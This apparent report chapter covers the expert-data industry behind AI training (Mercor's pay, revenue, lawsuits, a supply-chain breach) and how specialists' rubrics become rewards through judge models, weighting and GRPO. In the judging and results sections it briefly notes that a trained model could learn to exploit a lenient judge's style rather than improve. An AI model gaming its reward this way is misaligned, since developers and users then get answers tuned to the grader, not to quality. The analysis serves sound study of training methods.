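| Poets at Mercor | 150 |
| Licensed professionals, whole industry | 75–200 |
| Average AI trainer, whole industry | 31 |
| Simple tasks, whole industry | 12–25 |

Mercor's site lists an average of $111 an hour for its own specialists, while Foody has said about $125. Workers' accounts partly support the advertisements. The Italian lawyer Luca Sessini said his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour, and the physician Arshom Foroutan said the hourly pay matches what he earns as a doctor. At the lower end of the market, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported in April 2026 that a company was recruiting Swedish-speaking data labelers by promising at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

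Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that ratio, a developer pays around $167 for an hour that earns a specialist $111. If each rubric took one hour to write, rubrics for 20,000 requests, about the size of the medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards*, would cost more than $3 million.

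### The market in late 2026

On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody claimed the same day that Mercor had reached $3 billion in gross annualized revenue and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Annualized revenue is one month's sales, here $250 million, multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than revenue over the past year. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to the financial document obtained by The Information.

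Mercor's claims about its workforce need more caution. Foody wrote in November of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. A few months earlier, Dagens PS had reported a network of more than 100,000, a number Foody had given to the magazine *Fast Company*, so neither figure is an independent count. Mercor's other figures make five million hard to believe as a count of active workers. If two thirds of a month's $250 million in sales went to five million people, each would receive about $33, or about 18 minutes' pay at the average rate. If it went to 100,000 people, each would receive about $1,670, or 15 hours' pay, which is plausible for a side job. The five million probably includes everyone who has signed up.

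Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to *Fast Company*, as cited by Dagens PS. *Forbes* estimates its value at about $24 billion. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Gold that the whole market is worth at least $17 billion.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at around $29 billion. Meta also made Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Scale AI had long supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so the deal gave Meta a large stake in a supplier to its rivals.

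A few developers provide most of the demand for specialists. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products use. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When rival developers buy from the same vendor, the same specialists may influence several competing models, so the answers of two chatbots may be less independent than a reader expects. 茄子 reports that Mercor forecasts it will earn more from AI startups and large companies outside the field than from model developers by 2028. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds reinforcement learning environments that some researchers expect to replace human feedback for certain tasks.

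### Disputes over employment

Vendors usually engage specialists as independent contractors, who lack many of the protections that employees have. By April 2026, Mercor had faced three class-action lawsuits in seven months over its use of contractors, Futurism reports. In November 2025, contractors accused the company of dismissing them from one project and then offering them another at a much lower hourly rate. Workers also described long shifts, inexperienced managers and contracts that ended without warning. A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 alleges that Surge AI misclassified its annotators as independent contractors. The case had no public ruling by November 2026.

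These conditions may affect the data as well as the workers. A physician who expects a project to end without notice has little reason to spend unpaid time reconsidering a rubric criterion, though none of the lawsuits shows that this made Mercor's rubrics worse.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program connect to more than 100 language models. The maintainers said the attackers may have gotten in through a user's account on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. TechInformed reports that the malicious code searched computers for passwords, access keys and similar credentials and sent them to the attackers. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a security monitoring service, Mercor was the first organization to confirm publicly that the attack had breached it.

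The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor did not immediately respond when The Record asked about the claims. The company said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and hired outside forensic experts.

The theft threatened both Mercor's contractors and its clients. Contractors risked exposure of the material they had handed over to get the job, including, according to the lawsuits, interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of at least seven class actions by April 23. Some plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of using recorded interviews to train AI models and of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor said that it strongly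 disputes the "speculative claims" and complies with the law.

After the breach at Mercor, developers risked competitors learning their training methods, which they normally hide even from the specialists. Several rival laboratories use the same vendor, so one intrusion could expose the methods of all of them. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta had not resumed the work by July.

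### Training a replacement

Katya found it depressing that the company wanted her to train a model to do a bad version of the work she had lost. Chiao, by contrast, still practices medicine, and she told Gold she wants AI to take over the forms and charts that keep doctors from their patients. She also thinks some of what she knows can't be taught to a model this way, because it comes from sitting with a patient and noticing something that isn't in the history or lab values.

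Foody expects that within ten years most jobs will consist largely of training AI agents, which would benefit Mercor. He also says laboratories want three to four times as many specialists as Mercor can supply. But developers pay for tasks that models fail, so each kind of work is temporary. Once models reliably pass the tasks a lawyer can devise, for example, the developer has less reason to hire that lawyer, and the remaining work goes to people who have rarer knowledge or can judge what is hard to write down.

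## How a specialist's rubric becomes a training reward

A finished rubric is a list of sentences, each with a number. To turn the list into a reward, a developer needs a judge model, some arithmetic and a training algorithm, and choices about each affect what the trained model learns. Most commissioned rubrics stay private, but three companies have published sets that specialists wrote for testing finished models. Such rubrics can also supply rewards, and Scale AI used HealthBench's this way.

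### What specialists' rubrics look like

| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | OpenAI | Scale AI | NVIDIA |
| Fields | Medicine | Law, finance | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 80 |
| Specialists | 262 | 182 | 38 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | about 2,450 |
| Criteria per task | median of 11 | 10 to 30 | about 15 to 60 |
| Weights | positive and negative | -10 to 10 | 1 to 4 |

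Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a Chinese medical test at Alibaba and compare it with HealthBench, report in *ClinConsensus* that language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations. The physicians' judgment therefore shaped the standard for a good answer much more than the choice of what patients ask.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) asked lawyers and finance specialists for questions that they or their clients would care about. About 47% of the legal questions and 26% of the financial ones are written from a non-expert's point of view. The specialists weighted each rubric criterion by choosing one of six levels and then a number within it. Weights of 8 to 10 are for criteria an answer must meet, 4 to 7 for those that strengthen it, and 1 to 3 for welcome extras. Three matching negative levels cover faults. For example, an answer to a tax question might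 lose points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code, which deals with corporate spin-offs, when it is irrelevant.

Scale AI also gave the specialists rules for wording. Each criterion had to test one thing, in a yes-or-no form that most readers would judge the same way, and had to include all the information needed to decide. No criterion could repeat another, so that a model would not lose points twice for one mistake. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and at the end an independent expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Agreeing with a criterion is easier than thinking of it, though, and the check could not show what the first expert had left out.

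*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has far fewer tasks, but each one is much larger. Each task is work that a professional might hand to a junior colleague and that would fill a report of several pages. One finance task concerns IFFIm, an organization that raises money for vaccines on capital markets. One criterion is that the report says a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The specialists had to justify every criterion and could not use language models at any stage. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point, so even experienced professionals often fail to write a usable criterion on the first attempt. About 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% the retrieval of facts, and only 3% style.

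Each ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours, including writing the request and the rubric and marking three models' answers. The 20,000 rubrics priced in the previous section at more than $3 million, assuming one hour each, would cost about $33 million at ten hours each.

### Sampling and marking

The training loop starts with one request and its rubric. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can write many different answers to the same request. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses 16. Software turns the judge model's verdicts on each answer into one reward, and the training algorithm makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The loop then repeats with other requests.

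Judges usually mark one criterion at a time. *Autorubric*, which describes open-source software for rubric scoring, recommends calling the judge separately for each criterion, because when a judge marks several at once, its judgment of one tends to affect the others. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* average 7.5 criteria, so marking 16 answers to one request takes about 120 calls, and one pass through 20,000 requests takes about 2.4 million. Developers therefore prefer small, cheap judges.

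In ProfBench the judge is given only the answer and one criterion, without the original request, and replies yes or no. Even with little medical knowledge, it can easily check a criterion like "recommends about 150 units over the first four hours", but it could have little basis for applying one like "recommends a safe dose". The specialist has to write the necessary knowledge into the criterion because the judge may lack it.

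Model judges agree with specialists about as well as specialists agree with each other, at least in law and finance. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models mark the same answers to 101 tasks. The two experts' agreement was 0.589 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and OpenAI's small model o4-mini averaged 0.603 with the experts. A score near 0.6 still means frequent disagreement. ProfBench's annotators agreed much more closely, at 0.912 on a similar scale, perhaps because many of its criteria only name a fact that the report must state.

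A judge can also be consistently strict. In the Alibaba test, two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the same criteria as met, while GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9%. This does limited harm in training if the judge is equally strict with every answer, because the algorithm compares answers to the same request. Strictness that varies between answers is worse. Wang and colleagues found that a very small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, marked criteria as met 14.5 percentage points less often than the human annotators did for answers by OpenAI's o3, but only 0.7 points less often for answers by xAI's Grok 4. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to write in the style that the judge marks most leniently.

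### Adding up the weights

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *Autorubric* computes the reward as

$$r = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the highest total any answer could earn. The software raises any negative score to 0. If a rubric contains only negative criteria, the software starts each answer at 1 and subtracts for each criterion it meets.

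The previous section's rubric for the feverish newborn gives ten points for urging immediate care, three for giving the baby's age as the reason and minus eight for advising the parent to wait, so an answer can earn at most 13. An answer that says to go to a hospital now but doesn't give the reason scores 10/13, or 0.77. If it adds that the parent could wait until morning if the baby settles, it scores 2/13, or 0.15. An answer that explains the importance of age but still advises waiting totals -5, and one that only advises waiting totals -8. Clipping negative totals to 0 gives both answers the same reward, so training doesn't favor the better one. For some comparisons, Akyürek and colleagues instead rescale between the lowest and highest possible totals, which would give these two answers 0.14 and 0.

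*Rubrics as Rewards* prevents negative totals by phrasing criteria about faults so that an answer earns points for avoiding them. Every weight is then positive, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

### A worked example

One request in the medical training set is for the amount of sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (40, a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

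A language model wrote the rubric from this reference answer. The table shows the rubric applied to two possible answers. One applies the formula, recommends the dose, justifies the partial correction, uses the patient's data and warns of overcorrection. The other contains only the dose, the justification and the warning.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Longer answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
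| Applies the formula | Essential | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says what the base deficit indicates | Optional | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
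| Total | | 23 | 18 (0.78) | 10 (0.43) |

In the original rubric, the last criterion has a weight of -1 and is worded as an omission. The table counts it as +1 because the researchers give an answer credit for avoiding a pitfall.

A doctor at the bedside might well prefer the short answer, which has the dose, the reason and the warning. It gets less than half marks because the rubric gives 11 of its 23 points for showing the work, a weighting better suited to examining students than to helping a clinician in a hurry.

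Adding up weights also lets an answer make up for a serious omission with points from other criteria. An answer that met every criterion except the dose would score 18, the same as the longer answer in the table, without saying how much bicarbonate to give. An answer that calculated 780 mEq and recommended giving all of it, the overcorrection the rubric warns against, would earn 8 points for the formula and the patient's data. If a lenient judge added 3 for the steps, it would score 0.48, more than the short, safe answer.

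The researchers' runs instead gave each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall 0.9. With these weights, the longer answer scores 0.81, the short one 0.49 and the dangerous one at most 0.45, so the safe answer scores higher than the dangerous one. The answer without a dose still ties with the longer one at 0.81.

Scale AI's rules for PRBench would have caught some of these problems. The criterion for the formula overlaps with the one for its steps, the criterion for the partial correction overlaps with the one for the overcorrection risk, and the criterion for the patient's data combines four values. The rubric would also give a physician no credit for choosing a different initial dose, however good the reasons. This one example shows that small decisions about wording and weight can matter as much as the medical facts, but it doesn't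 show that models write worse rubrics than specialists do.

In their Chinese medical test, Zheng and colleagues give an answer no credit unless it meets at least ten of the case's 30 criteria, so that answers can't score by meeting a few scattered ones. They chose ten because physicians who answered 285 of the cases met 10.2 criteria on average, which also suggests that the rubrics describe much fuller answers than physicians usually write. But no single criterion is compulsory, so an answer could still pass without the most important fact.

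### Letting the judge weigh the criteria

In the other version of the reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge does the weighing. It reads the request $x$, the answer $y$ and the whole rubric, with each criterion $d_j$ labeled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives one overall score from 1 to 10:

$$r = f(x, y, d_1, \ldots, d_k)$$

Software rescales the score to between 0 and 1. This method takes one call to the judge per answer instead of seven or eight. A sensible judge could also let a dangerous dose outweigh a correct calculation, which a fixed sum can't do. But developers can no longer see which criteria produced the score, and the judge may follow the specialist's weights only loosely. Tone and flattery, which a checklist is meant to exclude, may also regain some influence.

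In the Scale AI experiments, the best results came from a judge that read the checklist and made an overall judgment. This is closer to older methods of automatic grading than one would expect from the formula. The researchers describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but brittle, and leave the choice between the two methods to developers.

### Updating the model

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others written for the same request. If $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the average, the advantage of answer $i$ is

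$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes the words of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model wrote four answers to the bicarbonate question, with 18, 10, 8 and 5 points. The average reward is 0.45, and the advantages are about +1.6, -0.05, -0.5 and -1.1. Training pushes the model strongly toward the longer answer and away from the worst one, while the probability of the short safe answer barely changes. If the other three answers had been weaker, the short answer would have had a positive advantage, and training would have pushed the model toward it.

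Dividing every reward in the group by 23 leaves the advantages unchanged, but it helps when comparing average scores across requests whose rubrics have different totals. Clipping can change the advantages because it can give two bad answers the same reward even when their rubric scores differ.

Many methods also subtract a penalty when the model moves far from its starting point. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and Shan and Shao include such a penalty in their general formula for rubric training.

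### What the training achieved

The main experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on about 20,000 medical requests and another on about 20,000 science requests, using rubrics that language models had written from reference answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses against these rubrics. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same starting model on scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o mini gave without a rubric.

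The rubric-trained models scored up to 31% higher than the plain-score models on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so for a model that scores 24% on HealthBench, a 31% gain is about seven percentage points.

GPT-4o mini, which had given the rewards in training, also graded the HealthBench answers in the final test. The test used physicians' criteria that the model had not seen in the main experiment, but a model can still learn what this judge accepts. For example, GPT-4o mini might accept a mention of a risk that a physician would find too vague. Some of the 31% may come from this, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The 7% on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because a program compares the chosen option with the correct one, and another model is used only when the program can't find the choice.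 However, the science requests came from topics selected to match those of GPQA-Diamond.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. In another medical comparison, the researchers trained the model with four different judges, each with and without rubrics. Rubrics raised the score from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o mini and from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A developer with a strong judge may gain less from rubrics than the headline figure.

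The researchers' comparison of physicians' and model-written rubrics on HealthBench requests also measures the effects of the rubric and the reference answer separately. Training on plain scores gave 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer, without a rubric, gave 31.7%, and using model-written rubrics without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Using both gave 35.9%. The rubric or the reference answer alone added about eight points, and the two together added about twelve.

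When the researchers scored every answer against the same four criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness), the model did worse than models trained on rubrics written for each request. A judge seems to need specific facts to check, such as the dose, and not just a reminder to look for correct answers.

The weights mattered less than the effort specialists put into them would suggest. Dropping the category labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, dropping the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. What appears to be the same full setup scored 35.9% in another comparison, so a difference of about a point may be chance, including the one between physicians' rubrics and model-written ones. Covering a wide range of criteria seems to have helped more than ranking them. But a language model wrote these rubrics, and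 the researchers suspect that it is bad at predicting which mistakes matter, because that often takes human experience. The result is therefore weak evidence about pitfalls that a physician would write.

### A run that rose and then fell

The small training run in *Autorubric* shows how such gains can fade. It trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B using verdicts from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The average score on the training requests rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then fell in the last two passes through the data. Memorizing the 321 training requests would have raised that score, so it does not explain the fall. Unstable updates are a likelier cause, though the researchers ran the experiment as a demonstration and did not set out to explain the fall.

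The score on the test requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of the ten checkpoints. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, but the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. A model with 4 billion parameters can learn to follow a format more easily than it can learn facts it lacks.

The researchers then had the original and improved models write new answers and had a different judge, GPT-5.4 mini, grade them. The gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be chance. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, it's unclear whether the model had learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly or had just been luckier with its first set. The best checkpoint came halfway through training, and the final one scored lower.

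## Demonstrations and reference answers written by specialists

Katya and her colleagues on the Mercor project wrote an ideal answer to each request before they wrote its checklist. Developers can also use the ideal answer in training, by having the model imitate it, giving it to a judge model as a standard for scoring other answers, or having a language model turn it into a rubric.

### Three uses of one answer

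In the earlier request, the parent of a feverish newborn mentions when the baby was born but not her age. A physician's ideal answer might be: "Your baby is only about six weeks old, so this fever needs a doctor tonight, even if she seems well. Please go to the emergency department now, and take her vaccination record."

Training a model to imitate this answer raises the probability of every word in it. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a word with a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total whether it is "now" or "record". Imitation keeps almost everything about the answer, including its order, its brevity, the physician's decision not to list the possible causes of a fever, and any incidental details. The example shows one acceptable answer and no bad ones, so the model can't learn from it that the urgency is essential but the vaccination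 record is optional.

A judge model can instead compare answers from the model in training with the physician's answer and score each one from 1 to 10. An answer can then earn a high score in completely different words, so the model picks up little of the physician's style. But the score doesn't show the judge's reasons. If the judge marked down an answer for telling the parent to call an ambulance when the physician had said to go to the hospital, the developer would see only a 6.

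The third use is to have a language model read the request and the answer and write criteria, such as "tells the parent to seek care immediately" and "gives the baby's age as the reason". Developers can inspect these criteria, and a small judge model can apply them. The criteria leave out tone and brevity unless the model writes criteria for them, and an incidental detail can become a requirement. Researchers at Handshake AI ran into this second problem while developing *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics. They had a model compare answers with an expert's answer and turn the differences into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which would have penalized other correct answers, so the researchers dropped this step.

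### Six sources of supervision

The HealthBench experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the source of the earlier comparison between physicians' and model-written rubrics, covers all three uses. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the 1,000 test conversations after each of the six training runs. GPT-4o mini scored the answers in every training run except the imitation run, and it graded all the test answers.

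| What the model learned from | Specialist's contribution | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | Answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's plain score | None | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against an expert answer | Answers | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | None | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | Criteria and weights | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on expert answers | Answers | 35.9% |

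The specialists contributed answers in three of the six runs, and those three had both the lowest and the highest scores. In this experiment, how the researchers used an expert answer changed the score by more than 15 points.

The 20.4% shows that imitation is a poor way to raise this score, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the physicians' answers or whether patients would get worse advice. The test rewards answers that meet many criteria, and *Rubricon* found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. Physicians who answered the Chinese test cases likewise met only about a third of the criteria. A model that learned to write exactly like these physicians would score the same as they did. The other five runs could also learn during training what the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepts, while the imitation run had no contact with it.

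### Where the specialist's knowledge enters

A model-written rubric alone did about as well as an expert's answer alone. Combining the expert's answer with the rubric added 3.9 points, the clearest sign in the experiment that the specialists' knowledge mattered, though the gain came from their answers rather than their criteria.

How much specialists contribute also seems to depend on which model writes the rubrics. The model in the table was OpenAI's o3-mini. In a separate comparison without reference answers, on slightly more training conversations, training with o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 32.4%, and training with GPT-4o's led to 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics came within 0.6 points of the physicians' without using any specialist's work. Differences of about a point may be chance here, so the results don't show whether human-written rubrics are better or worse than GPT-4o's or the ones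 based on expert answers. The researchers gave reference answers only to o3-mini in these comparisons, and a stronger rubric writer might have gained less from them.

A rubric that a model writes "from a reference answer" can also take very little from that answer. In one science example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that it dissolves better in ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria checks this fact. The others cover topics such as polarity, the solubility constant and the effect of emulsifiers, which the model took from the question or its own knowledge. Its instructions were to treat the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and to use it only as guidance.

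The researchers also support expert answers with a test in which judges had to pick the practitioner-approved answer over a deliberately worsened copy. Judges did better with rubrics based on reference answers than with rubrics written without them. But the approved answer was probably also the reference answer. If so, the rubrics described one of the two answers in each pair and would be expected to help judges find it.

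### What one small model cannot show

Even after the best run, Qwen2.5-7B missed almost two thirds of the available points. Many of these were probably for ordinary parts of a good health answer, such as asking about other symptoms or saying when to see a doctor, which any capable model can list. Training with rubrics written by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the one being trained, led to a score of 31.9%, almost as high as with o3-mini's rubrics. If the gain had depended on deep medical knowledge, rubrics from such a weak model would probably not have produced it.

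A leading developer, by contrast, gains little from model-written rubrics, because its newest model may be as capable as any model available to write them and will already meet most of their criteria. Specialists are most valuable to this developer for criteria that no model would have written. Qwen2.5-7B is a poor test of the value of such criteria, because it may lack the knowledge to act on them. Human-written rubrics could therefore matter more for a stronger model than the table suggests. The stronger model could also have caught up with the specialists, and the experiment can't show which is true.

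The study also covers only one subject, one starting model and one way of applying the rubric, the judge's overall score. The researchers report no error bars for the HealthBench scores, and no physicians or patients read the trained models' answers.

### Generating rubrics from strong and weak answers

Two papers from October 2026 try to get more from less expert work. In *Rubricon*, a model writes the whole rubric, and specialists contribute at most an example answer or their reasoning. GPT-5.1 first writes five draft rubrics for a request. The researchers then need a way to choose among the drafts without asking an expert, so they take five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a judge marks each answer three times on every criterion. The value of a criterion is the difference between the two models' pass rates, which the researchers call the strong-weak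 edge:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate}_{\text{strong}}(c) - \text{pass rate}_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

If GPT-5.1's answers pass in 12 of 15 markings and Llama's in 3 of 9, the edge is the difference in pass rates, 0.80 - 0.33 = 0.47. A criterion that every answer passes has an edge of zero and doesn't help separate good answers from bad ones. The draft with the highest average edge is selected.

The method then adds criteria in four steps. It takes useful ones from the losing drafts, then checks that the rubric covers everything the request asks for. Next, it writes deliberately bad answers and looks for faults the rubric would miss. Finally, it writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and another model call looks for what that answer still lacks. A pruning step deletes criteria with an edge below -0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet. The method runs the adding and pruning steps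 twice.

The method assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is usually true for facts and reasoning but less certain for other qualities. If GPT-5.1 gives worried parents long answers and Llama gives short ones, a criterion that rewards brevity will have a negative edge, and the method may delete it even if every pediatrician would keep it.

To test the rubrics, the researchers had eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, answer each request. They then ranked the answers twice, once by the generated rubric and once by an expert's, and measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across four collections, *Rubricon* averaged 0.428. The best competing method, which splits broad criteria into finer ones and filters them, averaged 0.393. On the health questions, *Rubricon* scored 0.388 and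 the competing method 0.365. A correlation of 0.43 among eight answers means that an answer's position in the two rankings typically differs by about two and a half places, compared with a little over three if the orders were unrelated. But each request had only one expert rubric, and rubrics written separately by two physicians might not produce the same ranking either.

Adding criteria did not always bring the rankings closer to the experts'. Pooling all five drafts gave an average of 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.402, lower than that of the refined rubrics with 32. For a question from someone whose friend was struggling to breathe after eating peanuts, the first rubric agreed well with the physicians' (0.613), but adding criteria reduced the agreement to 0.420. Showing the writing model experts' rubrics for other requests in the same collection didn't help. The researchers suggest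 that requirements differ too much between requests, which fits the earlier finding that four generic criteria made a poor reward.

They also trained two copies of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench requests, one with *Rubricon* rubrics and the other with rubrics from the competing method. On 500 other requests, the two models scored 0.739 and 0.708 of the points in physicians' criteria, up from about 0.61 before training. The gap of 0.03 is small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043), and it persisted when two other judges marked the same answers. The scores themselves depended much more on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, the better model scored only 0.571.

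The published comparison does not include a third copy of the model trained on the physicians' rubrics, although the researchers used those rubrics to choose their training settings. It shows which of two automatic methods works better, but not how much a specialist would have added. The researchers recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which would still save most of the time needed to write them from scratch. Handshake AI sells experts' work, so it could benefit from this advice, but a correlation of 0.43 also supports it.

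### A hundred expert judgments

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. They asked experts to grade only about 100 rewrites on whether the search results answered the question, and to explain their grades. From the explanations, the researchers made a single rubric for all requests, with four weighted criteria: the rewrite keeps the user's meaning (0.35), names the right people, places and dates (0.25), is specific (0.25), and is one clean line (0.15). A judge model gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, where 2 points earn the full weight and 1 point earns half. A rewrite with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75.

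The researchers then checked the judge's scores against the experts' overall grades for the same sample. For the reward, they combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results. The rubric score made up 15 to 45% of the reward, and its share within that range made little difference. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B on 79,000 questions and tested it on 9,000.

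| Reward | Answer among the first three results | Groups of rewrites with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | |
| Search succeeded or failed | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search results and expert rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

The last column measures a problem with simple pass-or-fail rewards, which can give the same reward to all eight of the model's rewrites of a question. If each rewrite succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, or 43% for a hard question with $p = 0.1$. In practice, 93.5% of the groups had equal rewards under the pass-or-fail measure, apparently because all eight rewrites usually succeeded. Grading the search results more finely reduced that share to 58.6%, but the model's searches were still no better than the users' original questions. They became better only with the rubric,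 which barely changed the number of useful groups (those with unequal rewards) but changed what the reward favored.

The abstract's gain of up to 6% is relative to a model trained with the pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than sending the user's question to the search engine unchanged. Compared with the unchanged question, the gain is about two points. The comparison with pass-or-fail training is also uneven, because the researchers replaced groups with equal rewards in the other runs but not in that one.

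It's harder to say what the experts contributed. The training and test questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions, and the four criteria would fit in any guide to writing search queries. The researchers describe the criteria as a general version for the pilot, to be replaced with ones from specialists in a field such as finance. They report no run with criteria written by a model alone, or with a plain judge score in place of the rubric. Bansal and colleagues show that a judge reading for meaning adds something to an automatic measure, but they don't test whether specialists are needed. A fixed list worked here, probably because rewriting search queries is the same job every time, while it failed in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

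### Whole pieces of professional work

Writing an answer to a patient takes a few minutes, but much professional work takes days and produces spreadsheets, drawings or slides. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of finished models for which OpenAI's researchers collected such work. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The researchers favored occupations with the highest total earnings and work done mostly on computers. Each of the 1,320 tasks consists of a request, often with files attached, and the product that a professional delivered. On average, the professionals had 14 years of experience and spent seven hours on a task.

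*GDPval* uses these deliverables as reference answers, but differently from the health experiments. OpenAI gave experts from the same occupation the request and the unlabeled products of a person and a model, and asked them to rank the products. This is the pairwise comparison of 2022 with much better-qualified judges. Each comparison took more than an hour, and OpenAI made nine for each of 220 tasks, so evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, or roughly a working year. No developer could pay for this on the hundreds of thousands of answers in a training run.

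Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, about the same as the 73% for InstructGPT's contractors, though the tasks were very different. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model because, for example, OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

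The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's product in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the experts' reasons are now more informative than the score. The most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting it to look at its files before delivering them removed the squares and raised its win rate by about five points. In NVIDIA's ProfBench, by contrast, only 3% of the criteria concern style. Experts judging a whole product evidently give its appearance more weight than experts writing criteria do, so a reward based only on written criteria may teach a model little about layout.

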